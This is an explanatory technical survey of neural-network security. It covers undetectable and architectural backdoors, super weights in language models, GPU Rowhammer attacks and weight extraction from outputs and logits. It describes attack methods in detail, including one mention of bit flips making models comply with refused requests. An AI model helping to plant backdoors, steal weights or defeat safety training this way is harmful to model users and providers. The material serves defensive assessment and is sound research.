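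Under these conditions, no test can reliably distinguish a backdoored network from an honest one, even with unlimited computing power. Honest networks of this kind also contain pairs of inputs with nearly identical outputs. The attacker can use a secret to find some of these pairs, but finding them without it is hard under a standard lattice assumption. If the first layer reduces n numbers to m, the best possible test has an advantage over guessing of roughly √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. This is 0.1 when the layer reduces 10,000 numbers to 100.

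Other researchers have extended full-access undetectability to some language models using obfuscation, a cryptographic method of making a program unreadable. Bogdanov and colleagues consider this far from practical, partly because even models without the hidden behaviour would have to contain obfuscated circuits.

The original full-access theorem and the construction by Bogdanov and colleagues both require the attacker to control the random numbers, so users who retrain the network with their own remove the backdoor. If the supplier does the training, Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the user provide the random numbers and ask for a mathematical proof that the supplier used them. Producing that proof would take considerably more computation than the training.

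Remedies that take less computation are less reliable. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an attacker can rewrite any network so that further gradient descent never changes it, whatever the loss, although a user who noticed that training had no effect would have good reason to be suspicious. Averaging the network's answers over several noisy copies of an input can also block a backdoor, but only if the noise is larger than the change the trigger makes, so an attacker who knows the noise level can design a trigger that makes a larger change.

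### Checking the design

An assessor can look for an architectural backdoor in the computation graph, which lists every operation in the network and how the operations connect. Comparing the graph with a published reference design may reveal an extra path from the input to a late layer, or a series of fixed operations with no weights. Langford and colleagues advise concentrating on the few places that handle raw inputs, final outputs or the results of frozen layers, because elsewhere an attacker who doesn't know the weights cannot design operations that recognise a trigger.

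A harmless network can differ from its reference design. For example, the version of ResNet18 in PyTorch's model library differs from both the original paper and a popular community version. Some large, harmless networks also contain structures that look like backdoors, and new designs may have no reference. At least one common tool for drawing networks shows only the parts that have parameters, so it leaves out most architectural backdoors.

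Before deployment, a compiler or export program converts the model into the form that will run, and a compromised one can add a hidden path. Assessors should therefore make the comparison on the final file, even though optimization makes it harder to read.

People can find backdoors added earlier by reviewing the source code, but they are not very good at it. Langford and colleagues asked 11 people from a university computer science department to inspect network code for two minutes at a time. The participants knew there might be backdoors, but found them in only 11 of 30 inspections of backdoored networks (37%). Eight of those 11 were in two of the six backdoored designs. Participants also suspected harmless code in 10 of 25 inspections of clean networks. One backdoor used letters from other alphabets that look like an ordinary "x". Only one of six people found it, even though the code editor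 displayed a warning. A simple program could search for such characters.

The survey calls these participants professional reviewers, but five of the 11 were undergraduates. An expert with more time would probably do better, at least with image classifiers like these. In *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026) added a hidden path to several models that process both images and text. They argue that such paths are even harder to find in these models, which combine many modules.

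Language models can help review the code. In January 2024, Google's Bard identified three of Langford and colleagues' six backdoors when asked whether anything in the code was suspicious, while GPT-3.5 identified almost none. Both also flagged harmless parts of the code as suspicious. Current models are much more capable, but if one finds nothing suspicious, that still doesn't prove the code is safe.

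An assessor can rebuild the network without having to find the backdoor, by taking the architecture from a trusted source and loading the supplied weights into it. This should preserve accuracy if the hidden path played no part in normal operation. In Briglia and colleagues' attack, the supplied weights include an extra list of numbers that the hidden path adds to the model's activations. Loading the weights into a clean design might expose this list, because the design has no place for it. But rebuilding does not remove a backdoor in the weights themselves, and a compromised compiler can put the hidden path back. The assessor therefore also needs a trusted compiler, and should compare the graph again after the build.

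If no trusted definition exists, the user can add small trainable layers before and after the suspect network. Langford and colleagues found that this disrupted their backdoors with little loss of accuracy, because the added layers distort the trigger before it reaches the detector. However, the hidden path remains, and another input might activate it.

### Suspected cases outside research

By July 2025, scanners had flagged possible architectural backdoors in publicly available models, but nobody had publicly shown that one worked. In their survey, Childress and colleagues report that the security company Protect AI had scanned 4.47 million model versions on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and raised about 352,000 warnings of all kinds across 51,700 models. Far fewer warnings concerned architecture, and the survey mentions 57 suspicious computation graphs in one file format, ONNX.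 One flagged file was SoccerTwos.onnx.

The survey is inconsistent about these findings. It calls them the first confirmed examples outside research, but elsewhere notes that no public analysis has shown that the hidden paths can be triggered. It ultimately treats them as suspicious, which fits the evidence better because a scanner can detect an unusual structure without establishing what it does or why someone put it there.

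A design can also be dangerous by accident. Servers often process several users' requests together in a batch. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (2025) demonstrates backdoors in language models that let one user read or control the responses to others in the same batch. According to Childress and colleagues, the same researchers scanned 1,680 ONNX models and found 269 that could leak data between requests. These models misused a standard operation in a way that shared information across the batch, and did not contain a planted backdoor.

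## Language models that depend on a single weight

An architectural backdoor works because one path through the design can overwhelm everything the network has learned. In some language models, ordinary training produces a single weight with comparable influence. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found that Llama-7B, which has almost seven billion parameters, writes gibberish after one particular weight, which they call a super weight, is set to zero.

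They assessed the damage partly by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. To calculate it for a text of n tokens, we multiply the probabilities that the model gave to each actual next token, take the nth root to average them, and divide 1 by the result. If a model gives two tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the product is 1/16, its square root is 1/4, and the perplexity is 4. The model is then as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

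| Llama-7B | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | Average accuracy on seven tests |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.67 | 70.1% |
| 7,000 other large weights set to zero | 6.08 | 69.2% |
| Super weight set to zero | 1,211 | 35.1% |
| Super weight set to zero, extreme activation restored | 721 | 50.1% |

Removing 7,000 other weights, some of them larger than the super weight, lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

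### From one weight to the next word

The super weight is in a feedforward layer near the start of the model, where it connects one hidden neuron to one of the numbers in a token's vector. The layer updates each number in the vector by adding a sum of products, each of which is a hidden neuron's activation multiplied by a weight. Usually no single product matters much, but the super weight and the activation it multiplies are both unusually large. If the activation were 300 and the weight 2, their product would add 600 to a sum whose other terms might be below 1.

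Residual connections carry this extreme value through the later layers at the same size, whatever the prompt. When Yu and colleagues set the super weight to zero, the value fell by 75%.

Normalization then spreads the effect to the rest of the vector. In the earlier example of a vector with one value of 1,000 and 2,879 values of 1, normalization shrank the ordinary values to about 0.05. If the extreme value falls by 75%, to 250, the ordinary values become about 0.21, so later layers would receive ordinary values about four times as large as those they were trained on. Qiu's *On the Functional Role of Outliers in Large Language Models* proposes that the purpose of extreme values is to do this rescaling.

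Removing the super weight shifts the model's probability from meaningful words to common words and punctuation. In Llama-7B, "the" became about twice as likely, a full stop five times as likely and a comma ten times as likely. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicted "cold" with a probability of 81.4%. Without the super weight, its top prediction was "the", at 9.0%.

The extreme activation explains only part of the damage. Restoring it while leaving the super weight at zero recovered about 43% of the lost accuracy. This figure may be too high, because two of the seven restored scores match the original model's to two decimal places, which could be a copying error. On the other five tests, the recovery was about 31%.

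### Why a multiple-choice test can miss the damage

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag repeated the experiment on five models in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (July 2026). They used super weights that Yu and colleagues had located. The accuracy figures are for ARC-Easy, a science test where most questions have four options, so guessing gives about 25%.

| Model | Weights set to zero | Perplexity | Accuracy |
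|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.09 → 47,951 | 60.6% → 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.59 → 42,024 | 73.3% → 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.48 → 3,543 | 81.9% → 34.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 8.08 → infinite | 80.3% → 25.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 3 | 7.44 → infinite | 80.8% → 25.1% |

For OLMo-7B, the two measures seem to describe different models. Perplexity rose about 4,400-fold, yet the model still answered most questions correctly.

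A multiple-choice test only compares the listed answers. Suppose an intact model gives four answers probabilities of 0.2, 0.05, 0.02 and 0.01, and damage divides all four by 4,000. The first answer is still the most likely of the four, so the score doesn't change. Perplexity depends on the probabilities themselves, so it rises 4,000-fold. When the model writes freely, it can choose any token, and a comma may now be more likely than any of the four answers.

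Llama-7B shows the same contrast. On PIQA, which offers two options, its accuracy fell from 78.7% to 59.9%, still above the 50% expected from guessing. On LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage and offers no options, it fell from 73.5% to 0.5%.

This explains how OLMo-7B could keep its accuracy, but not why the others lost theirs. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B are about as large as OLMo-7B and dropped to chance, which counts against Subramanian and colleagues' suggestion that its size protected it. The damage to OLMo-7B may have been incomplete, since Yu and colleagues list four super weights for it and the replication removed two. Whatever the cause, an assessor who checks a model for damage should have it write some text as well as answer multiple-choice questions.

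### Which models have super weights

Subramanian and colleagues also tried to find super weights by size alone. They set the two largest weights to zero in each of five other models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Perplexity changed by less than 0.2% and accuracy on ARC-Easy by less than half a point, even though the largest weights in the Qwen model were about 1.20, compared with 0.83 in OLMo-1B.

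They conclude that not all language models have the weakness, but the experiment does not establish that. Yu and colleagues located super weights by the extreme activations they produce, and the replication did not apply that method to these five models. The result does confirm that removing a large weight is harmless if the weight is never multiplied by a large activation.

Wesel (2025), a company blog post titled *Language models are getting harder to kill*, offers better evidence that some models lack super weights. Wesel used activations to search several mixture-of-experts models, the same type as gpt-oss-20b. All had extreme activations and therefore candidate weights, but only Qwen3-MoE stopped writing coherent text when the candidates were set to zero. It depended on three weights, each in a different expert. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* had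 already reported that such models can depend on a handful of experts, and the three weights were in experts it had identified.

Wesel suspects that most of these models avoid the problem because their training penalises them for relying too heavily on any one expert. Qwen3-MoE applies the penalty more loosely, which lets its experts specialise. Testing this would require expensive training runs, so it remains a guess. Removing the three weights also reduced attention to the first token, so some of the damage may come from weakening the attention sink.

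Searching for these weights with a single prompt can be misleading. Wesel found that some extreme activations appeared with one demonstration prompt but not in an average over 100 varied prompts. In OLMo-1B, by contrast, Subramanian and colleagues found nine positions that produced the largest activations in all 1,000 passages they tried. An assessor should use many prompts and then confirm each candidate by removing it.

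### An important weight can be useless to train alone

Training only the few weights that matter so much might be an efficient way to adapt a model. Subramanian and colleagues tried this with OLMo-1B, which scored 60.65% on ARC-Easy before any further training.

| What they trained | Parameters trained | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Selected important weights | 100 | 25.30% |
| Selected important weights | 4,096 | 26.30% |
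| Important weights and their neighbours | 36,864 | 25.59% |
| Random weights in the same layers | 4,096 | 64.18% |
| A small coordinated change to every weight in those layers | 1.31 million | 68.77% |

Training the important weights left the model performing at chance, while training the same number of randomly chosen weights improved it. The random result comes from a single run, but the 38-point gap is large. The last row uses LoRA, a common method that trains two small tables of numbers and multiplies them to get a change for every weight in a larger table.

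The researchers think the important weights work only in combination with the weights around them, so changing only the important weights breaks the combination. The step size may also have contributed. All the runs used the same one, which may have suited the random weights but been far too large for the important ones. Changing a weight by 0.01 changes the output by 3 if the weight multiplies an activation of 300, but by only 0.001 if it multiplies an activation of 0.1. In the run with 36,864 parameters, the loss rose from 2 to 202, much as the door network's loss did when a training step overshot.

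It is also unclear which weights were trained. According to the paper's methods section, they were chosen by size, but according to its limitations section, they were the positions from Yu and colleagues, who list only two for OLMo-1B. Most of the 100 to 8,192 trained weights must have been others, probably the largest. The experiment shows that a group of weights containing a few vital ones can be a poor choice for training, but it doesn't show the effect of training the super weights alone.

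### How a computer stores a weight

Setting a weight to zero is a deliberate experiment. A fault in memory can also change a weight, and the result depends on how the computer stores the number. A common 16-bit format uses one bit for the sign, five for the exponent and ten for the fraction:

value = ± 2^(exponent − 15) × (1 + fraction/1024)

For 0.5, the exponent is 14 (01110 in binary) and the fraction is 0. Flipping one bit, from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0, gives these results:

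| Bit flipped | 0.5 becomes |
|---|---|
| Sign | −0.5 |
| Highest exponent bit | 32,768 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.5005 |

The highest exponent bit is 0 in every number between −2 and 2, which includes nearly all the weights of a typical network. In the 16-bit format, flipping it multiplies most of these weights by 65,536, so 0.01 becomes about 655. Flipping it in a number from 1 up to 2 instead produces an exponent reserved for special values. In both the 16-bit and the 32-bit format, 1 becomes infinity and 1.5 becomes "not a number", a code that makes the result of every later calculation that uses it "not a number" too. In a weight of 2, the bit is already 1, and flipping it gives zero. If this happened to the output weight of −2 in the door network from the first section, the network would output 2 instead of 0 when both sensors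 read 1.

Language models often use bf16, a number format with eight exponent bits and seven fraction bits. The exponent bits give it a wide range, so flipping the highest one changes 0.5 to about 1.7 × 10³⁸.

Quantization stores weights or activations in fewer bits, usually as whole numbers that share a scale. If a weight is stored as an 8-bit whole number, flipping one of its bits changes it by at most about half of the range, which limits the damage. But flipping a bit in the scale changes every weight that shares it.

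Extreme values make quantization harder. If a group of values lies between −1 and 1, an 8-bit format can space its 256 levels about 0.008 apart. Adding one value of 100 stretches the spacing to about 0.4, so the ordinary values share about six levels. Yu and colleagues avoided this by removing the extreme activation before quantizing the rest and restoring it afterwards. In OLMo-7B, simple 8-bit quantization raised perplexity from 7.51 to 8.70, but with this change it rose only to 7.80. A quantized model can behave differently from the original, so an assessor should test the version that users will get.

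### One flipped bit in a graphics card

Most neural networks run on graphics processing units (GPUs), which hold the weights in their own memory while the model runs. Rowhammer is a weakness of memory chips that lets one program change bits that belong to another. Researchers had studied it in ordinary computer memory for a decade before *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) demonstrated it on a separate graphics card, Nvidia's RTX A6000.

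In an attack on five image classifiers with 16-bit weights, flipping the highest exponent bit of one weight reduced ResNet50's accuracy from 80.26% to 0.08%. The test has 1,000 classes, so guessing would give 0.1%. The accuracy of the other four classifiers fell just as far. Flipping a fraction bit had almost no effect, lowering ResNet50's accuracy to 80.24% at worst.

These figures are the worst of 50 attempts, each on a different weight. A single attempt often did little, even with the highest exponent bit. On average, the worst of two attempts on a classifier removed about 20% of its original accuracy, and the worst of eight removed more than 99%.

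An earlier simulation, which Lin and colleagues cite, found that almost half of a classifier's weights were vulnerable to a flip in this bit. If one bit in 16 is dangerous in half the weights, about 3% of random flips would do serious damage. This estimate is rough because real flips favour some bit positions and networks differ. It fits the evidence that most flips are harmless, but at that rate, 22 random flips would have about an even chance of including a serious one.

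A random bit flip is very unlikely to hit a super weight, because there are only a few among billions of weights. It can still do damage, since flipping the highest exponent bit can create an extreme value in almost any weight. Super weights matter more when an attacker can choose which bits to flip. An attacker can also cause changes that an accuracy test might not detect. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that used bit flips to make language models comply with requests they had been trained to refuse.

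GPUHammer requires the attacker to run programs on the same graphics card as the victim, which can happen when cloud customers share one. Cloud operators are therefore more at risk than home users, according to the University of Toronto's *U of T researchers find GPU vulnerability with catastrophic effects*.

### Error-correcting memory and its limits

Nvidia responded in July 2025 by advising customers to turn on error-correcting code (ECC), as TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* reported. ECC stores extra check bits with the data. On these cards, each group of 16 bytes, which can hold eight 16-bit weights, probably has one byte of check bits. With that, the card can correct any single flip in the group and detect any two. Three or more flips may go undetected or cause the card to change a bit that hadn't flipped.

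Error-correcting code (ECC) was enough to stop GPUHammer. It takes up about 6% of the memory and slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10% in the researchers' tests, so some operators leave it off. In 2026 the GPUBreach researchers found two cloud providers that offered GPUs with ECC off by default.

GPUBreach, which also assumes that ECC is off, gains control of the card's entire memory by changing the records that determine which memory each program may use. Lin and colleagues used this control to copy a language model's weights and to steal cryptographic keys. They also changed one instruction in a standard Nvidia library, which reduced the accuracy of image classifiers from as much as 80% to 0%. The weights stayed the same, so checking them would not have revealed the attack. The attack could also take over the host computer from the card.

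In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) then defeated ECC. On four Nvidia workstation cards with ECC off, they produced between 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte, up to 500 times as many as the best earlier attack. The parts of memory they tested had about 189,000 flips in total. Only 387 of the 16-byte groups had two flips, and two groups had three. ECC would have corrected more than 99% of the flips, but an attacker needs only a few of the rest.

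With ECC on, the researchers caused about one uncorrectable error per hour on the A6000. Each error stopped every program on the card until someone reset the card. They also took control of the host computer, once through an error that ECC missed and once in the few milliseconds between an error's detection and the shutdown.

ECC is still worth turning on, because it blocks the simpler attacks and corrects ordinary memory faults. Lin and colleagues found that the stronger attack produced no bit flips on the newer cards they tested, or on cards with high-bandwidth memory, the type used in most data-centre GPUs for large models. They warn that other access patterns may work on those cards.

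After GPUThor, OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing power for research, told its members to check that error-correcting code (ECC) was on and that the host limited which parts of the host's memory the GPU could access. It said a driver update alone would not fully solve the problem. Longer-term remedies include stronger error correction and memory that counts accesses to each row and refreshes neighbouring rows before their bits flip.

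### Checking weights while the model runs

A hash of the model file detects tampering in storage but not these flips, which happen in the card's memory after the weights have been loaded. The operator can instead calculate checksums of the loaded weights at regular intervals and reload the model if one changes. A simpler check is to compare each loaded weight with the largest value in the original file, since a weight of 655 would stand out in a network whose weights are all below 2.

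Neither check would catch the altered instruction in GPUBreach. To detect it, the operator can run a fixed set of inputs and compare the outputs with those from a separate, trusted machine. For a language model, the operator should compare the logits or the perplexity of a known text, allowing for rounding differences. The operator can also watch the card's count of corrected errors, because a sudden rise may indicate an attack. However, Lin and colleagues found that the count becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors.

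## How a network's outputs can reveal its weights

GPUBreach copied a language model's weights by taking control of the memory that held them. An attacker without access to the machine can sometimes recover weights by choosing inputs and studying the outputs. How much the outputs reveal depends on the activation function, the architecture and the numbers the provider returns.

### What a bend reveals

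Suppose a network has one hidden neuron and computes y = 3·ReLU(2x − 1). When x is below 0.5, 2x − 1 is negative, so the output is 0. Above 0.5, the output rises by 6 for each unit of x. The outputs for 0, 0.5, 1 and 2 are 0, 0, 3 and 9.

Someone who sees only inputs and outputs can find that the output bends at x = 0.5. The weighted sum is zero there, so the bias must be −0.5 times the input weight. The slope changes from 0 to 6 at the bend, so the product of the input and output weights must be 6. The individual weights stay unknown, because 6·ReLU(x − 0.5) and ReLU(6x − 3) give the same output for every x.

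If we multiply a ReLU neuron's input weights and bias by a positive number and divide its output weights by the same number, the network's function doesn't change. This is called scaling symmetry. *Beyond Scalar Probes* (Abad, Carlet and colleagues, 2026) also describes a second symmetry, in which neurons in a layer can change places if their connections move with them. An attacker doesn't need to work out which of these equivalent versions the original network uses, since they all behave identically.

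When a neuron has several inputs, the slope changes at a bend reveal the ratios between its input weights. In 3·ReLU(2x1 + 4x2 − 1), the slope changes by 6 along x1 and by 12 along x2, so the second weight must be twice the first. From these ratios and the bend's location, the attacker can work out all the neuron's input weights and its bias, up to one common factor.

Finding the sign of that factor takes extra work, because a bend shows where a neuron switches but not on which side it is active. The function 3·ReLU(1 − 2x) + 6x − 3 equals the original everywhere, although its neuron is active below 0.5 instead of above. In a larger network, other neurons could supply the straight part, 6x − 3, so the attacker has to determine each neuron's sign separately.

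Layers of ReLU neurons still produce a function made of straight pieces, and each bend marks a neuron switching on or off. The attacker recovers the first layer, calculates its outputs, and treats them as the inputs to the second.

### From full outputs to labels alone

Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, treated recovering a network's weights from its outputs as a code-breaking problem, with the weights as the secret key. They recovered a network of about 100,000 parameters, trained to recognise handwritten digits, in under an hour using about three million queries. The copy's output differed from the original's by at most 0.00000003 on any input. They assumed that the attacker knew the architecture, could submit any numbers as input, and received the network's complete output, computed in 64-bit arithmetic.

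Finding the signs was a bottleneck, because each added neuron doubles the time needed to search every combination. In 2024, Canales-Martínez and colleagues replaced the search with a polynomial-time method, whose running time grows only as a fixed power of the network's size. They recovered a network with 1.2 million parameters, according to *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (Shi and Fu, 2026). In *Navigating the Deep* (2026), Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues then carried out the whole process on deeper trained networks.

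An attacker can find bends even when a network returns only a label, such as "cat" or "dog". Researchers once regarded this restriction as a defence, since the attacks described so far all need numerical outputs. Suppose a classifier answers "alarm" when x2 is greater than 3·ReLU(2x1 − 1), and "no alarm" otherwise. On a graph, the boundary between the two answers is level until x1 = 0.5 and then climbs with a slope of 6. By tracing this boundary, an attacker finds the same bend and change of slope as before.

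Carlini and other colleagues published a polynomial-time method based on this idea in 2025, but in their tests on trained networks they read some values from inside the network. Ito, Miura and Todo were the first to recover trained deep networks from labels alone, in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026). Their method finds the signs from data the attacker has already collected, using about 50 observations per neuron, compared with 100 to 1,000 for the earlier method.

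The September 2026 demonstration used networks 16 neurons wide with four or six hidden layers, trained on small pictures of digits and clothing. The copies gave the same label as the originals on more than 98% of 100,000 test inputs made of random numbers. Agreement on real pictures could be higher or lower. The networks were also tiny, with about 14,000 parameters each for 28-by-28-pixel images.

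### Neurons that never switch

The same three researchers, Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), had earlier questioned whether label-only recovery takes polynomial time in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* They pointed out that the 2025 method has to observe every neuron switching. If the layer before our example neuron always sends it values above 0.5, the neuron only computes the straight line 6x − 3, with no bend for the method to observe.

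In their trained networks, some neurons in deeper layers almost never switched, and the number of queries needed to see a switch grew exponentially with depth. Missing a neuron that is always off does no harm to the attack, because that neuron contributes nothing. But a neuron that is always on affects every later layer, so missing even one can stop the attack.

They work around this by inferring such a neuron's effect from bends in the next layer. The copy then behaves like the original as long as those neurons stay on, which is almost always. The 2026 attack does the same. The doubt about polynomial time therefore applies mainly to exact recovery, and a copy that behaves the same in practice is easier to get.

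Recovering weights from outputs is still hard for larger networks. In *Extraction meets Distillation*, Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) tried to copy two classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, the collection of small images from the backdoor experiments. They used gradients and internal activations that a real attacker would not have, but their copies agreed with the originals on only 56% and 58% of images. They also warn that high agreement would not prove that the weights match.

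### Smooth activation functions

In 2020, Carlini and colleagues wrote that an activation function not made of straight pieces would prevent their attack. Many language models use such functions, mainly GELU and SiLU. SiLU(z) is z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which is close to ReLU far from zero but curves gradually where ReLU has a corner.

*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks with Non-Linear Activations* (Asselineau, Derbez and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that overcomes this protection. It recovers weights and biases from networks with GELU, SiLU and several other smooth activation functions by measuring how the slope of the network's output changes. For some of these functions, finding a neuron's weights up to a common factor is easier than with ReLU. The attack can also identify the activation function if the provider keeps it secret.

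*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) surveys common activation functions and shows that the smooth functions GELU and SiLU lack ReLU's scaling symmetry. For example, at x = 1, 3·ReLU(2x − 1) and 6·ReLU(x − 0.5) both equal 3, but with SiLU in place of ReLU, the first gives 2.19 and the second 1.87. A larger input weight makes the smooth curve tighter, so the curve's shape can reveal the weight's size, which ReLU hides. The weight's sign remains ambiguous because SiLU(z) and SiLU(−z) differ only by the straight line z.

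In *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*, Hasan and Vassilev (2026) applied the idea to transformers. A neuron's output changes only when the input moves along the direction of its weights, so the curvature it adds points in that direction. They queried a feedforward layer in small image-recognising transformers 8,193 times and closely recovered the directions of most neurons' weights. They then fitted the remaining parameters and put the copied layer into the original model. The model gave the same answer as before on more than 92% of images.

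One set of measurements takes 2d² + 1 queries, where d is the length of the layer's input vector. Here d was 64. In gpt-oss-20b, d is 2,880, so one set would take about 16.6 million queries.

### The gated layers in language models

Most recent language models use the gated feedforward layers described earlier, in which a neuron with weighted sums a and b typically outputs SiLU(a)·b. The methods above don't cover this product, but in August 2026 Shi and Fu published a method that does, for layers without biases.

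Part of the method compares the outputs for an input and for the same input with every sign reversed, which also reverses the signs of the two sums, a and b. If a = 2 and b = 3, the neuron outputs 5.28 for the original input and 0.72 for the reversed one. The average of the two outputs is always ab/2, which is 3 here. Half their difference, here 2.28, depends on b and on the size of a, but not on the sign of a. The attacker can therefore work out the sizes first and then use the averages to find the signs.

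| Model | Part of the layer recovered | Typical error in the copy's output |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, six layers | All 1,024 inputs, 128 of 1,024 outputs | Below 0.001% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, one layer | 256 inputs, 128 outputs | 0.2% |
| Gemma-3-1B, one layer | All 1,152 inputs and outputs | 0.5% |

These models are public, so the researchers could compare the recovered weights with the real ones. None of the copies matched every stored weight. The models in the table ran in 64-bit arithmetic, which language models rarely use. In four tests with lower-precision arithmetic, the typical error was between 0.3% and 4.6%.

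The most important limit of Shi and Fu's method is that it needs direct access to a single layer. They fed numbers straight into the layer and read what came out, which took about 28 million queries for some of the Qwen layers. A customer of a commercial model can submit only text and see only what comes out of the last layer. Nobody has shown how to work back from a model's final output to the output of one such layer. Hasan and Vassilev's attack needs the same kind of access, but it could still matter where a company splits a model between machines, because someone who controls one machine may be able to query another machine's layers directly.

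### Measuring the power supply

Someone who has the device that runs a network can also measure how much power the device uses, which varies slightly with the numbers it is processing. People have long used this method to extract secret keys from devices that encrypt data, and it can recover some weights too. In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) found that recovering a whole network is much harder than the method's success with secret keys suggests.

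In simulations without measurement noise, recovering a key of AES, a standard cipher, took fewer than ten recordings, while recovering the exact weights of even a simple network could take more than 150,000. Recovering approximate weights that preserved the network's accuracy took 5,000 recordings for a network with 8 layers and 20,000 for one with 11. For ResNet-18, counted as 21 layers, 200,000 were not enough. With realistic noise, recovering the first layer alone took more than ten million recordings.

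Rounding is one cause. In the 16-bit format described earlier, numbers between 8 and 16 are about 0.008 apart. If a neuron's running total is 8, adding 0.001 or 0.003 leaves it at 8, so two different weights can produce the same result and the same power consumption. Deeper layers are also harder to attack. A classifier discards detail from layer to layer, so the values in deeper layers vary less from input to input and give the attacker less to compare.

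*A Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Non-Fully Connected Deep Neural Networks* (2024) used physical measurements to divide networks on a microcontroller into simpler linear parts, and then recovered the weights from output labels. Anyone assessing a device that customers can open should therefore consider physical attacks and attacks that use outputs together.

### Why full logits reveal a model's width

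The weights of a language model's final projection are easier to recover from its outputs than those of its inner layers, because no later layer transforms the projection's results. No activation function follows it either, so each logit is a weighted sum of the numbers in the last hidden vector.

Suppose a model knows only four words and its last vector has two numbers, p and q. Let the projection compute these logits:

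open = p, shut = q, locked = p + q, broken = p − q

| Prompt | Last vector (hidden) | open | shut | locked | broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (2, 1) | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Second | (1, 3) | 1 | 3 | 4 | −2 |
| Third | (3, 4) | 3 | 4 | 7 | −1 |

An attacker who sees only the last four columns will notice that the third row is the sum of the first two. Every other prompt also gives a mixture of the first two rows, such as twice the first minus the second. If the four logits were unrelated, it would take four independent rows to produce all the others, but two are enough here, so the last vector must contain two numbers.

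The same reasoning applies to a full-size model such as gpt-oss-20b. Its logits form a list of 201,088 numbers, but once an attacker has collected 2,880 independent lists, every further list is a weighted sum of those. Rounding makes the match slightly inexact, so the attacker looks for the point at which new lists add nothing larger than rounding error.

The rows also reveal the projection's weights, up to a change of coordinates. A model that stored p + q and p − q instead of p and q could produce exactly the same logits with different weights. This ambiguity is larger than the one from rescaling single ReLU neurons, because all the coordinates can mix.

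### What researchers recovered from commercial models

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues tested this on five OpenAI models, with the company's permission, in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). OpenAI's API, the interface through which other programs use its models, returned only the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens instead of the full logits. But it also let customers raise or lower the logits of chosen tokens, a feature called logit bias. Customers could therefore bring other tokens into the top five and, over many queries, compare the logits of the whole vocabulary.

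| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently found the same leak and published an estimate of about 4,096 for gpt-3.5-turbo in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, so withholding the number gave little protection.

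The method measures the width a model actually uses, which may differ from the width it was designed to have. For GPT-2 Small, whose vectors have 768 numbers, the method gave 757. Carlini and colleagues found that this was because the model effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

A model's width is a clue to its total size, but the projection contains only a small share of the parameters, less than 3% in gpt-oss-20b. The 2024 researchers saw no obvious way to recover the layers before it, and no immediate practical harm from revealing the projection itself.

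Assessors can also use this leak to identify models. Finlayson and colleagues point out that each model's logits follow their own pattern of mixtures, which works like a fingerprint. With enough outputs, a customer can check whether a provider has changed a model without saying so, or identify which known model a product is running.

### Restricting what the interface returns

OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs after Carlini and colleagues warned them, which made the attack impossible or more expensive. The simplest change is to remove logit bias or replace it with a list of banned tokens. A provider can also refuse requests that combine logit bias with log-probabilities. This makes the attack more expensive but doesn't prevent it, because an attacker can still use logit bias alone to work out the logits by finding how large a bias each token needs to become the model's top choice.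 The best method using only logit bias took 3.7 queries per logit, compared with one query for every four logits when both features were available.

Another option is to disguise the width. The researchers made GPT-2 Small appear to have 1,024 dimensions by adding small random contributions to its logits. This misleads an attacker about the model's size and barely affects its predictions.

Rounding the outputs is an older idea. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) tested it on simpler models and found that attacks using scores rounded to two or three decimal places were weaker, but still far better than attacks using labels alone.

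Rounding a network's output hides the effect of small input changes, but an attacker can make larger ones. Suppose our first network rounds its output to one decimal place. Moving x from 1 to 1.001 raises the true output from 3 to 3.006, which rounds to 3, so the slope appears to be zero. Moving x from 1 to 2 raises the output from 3 to 9, which gives the correct slope of 6. Larger steps may cross another neuron's bend, which limits how far the attacker can move x.

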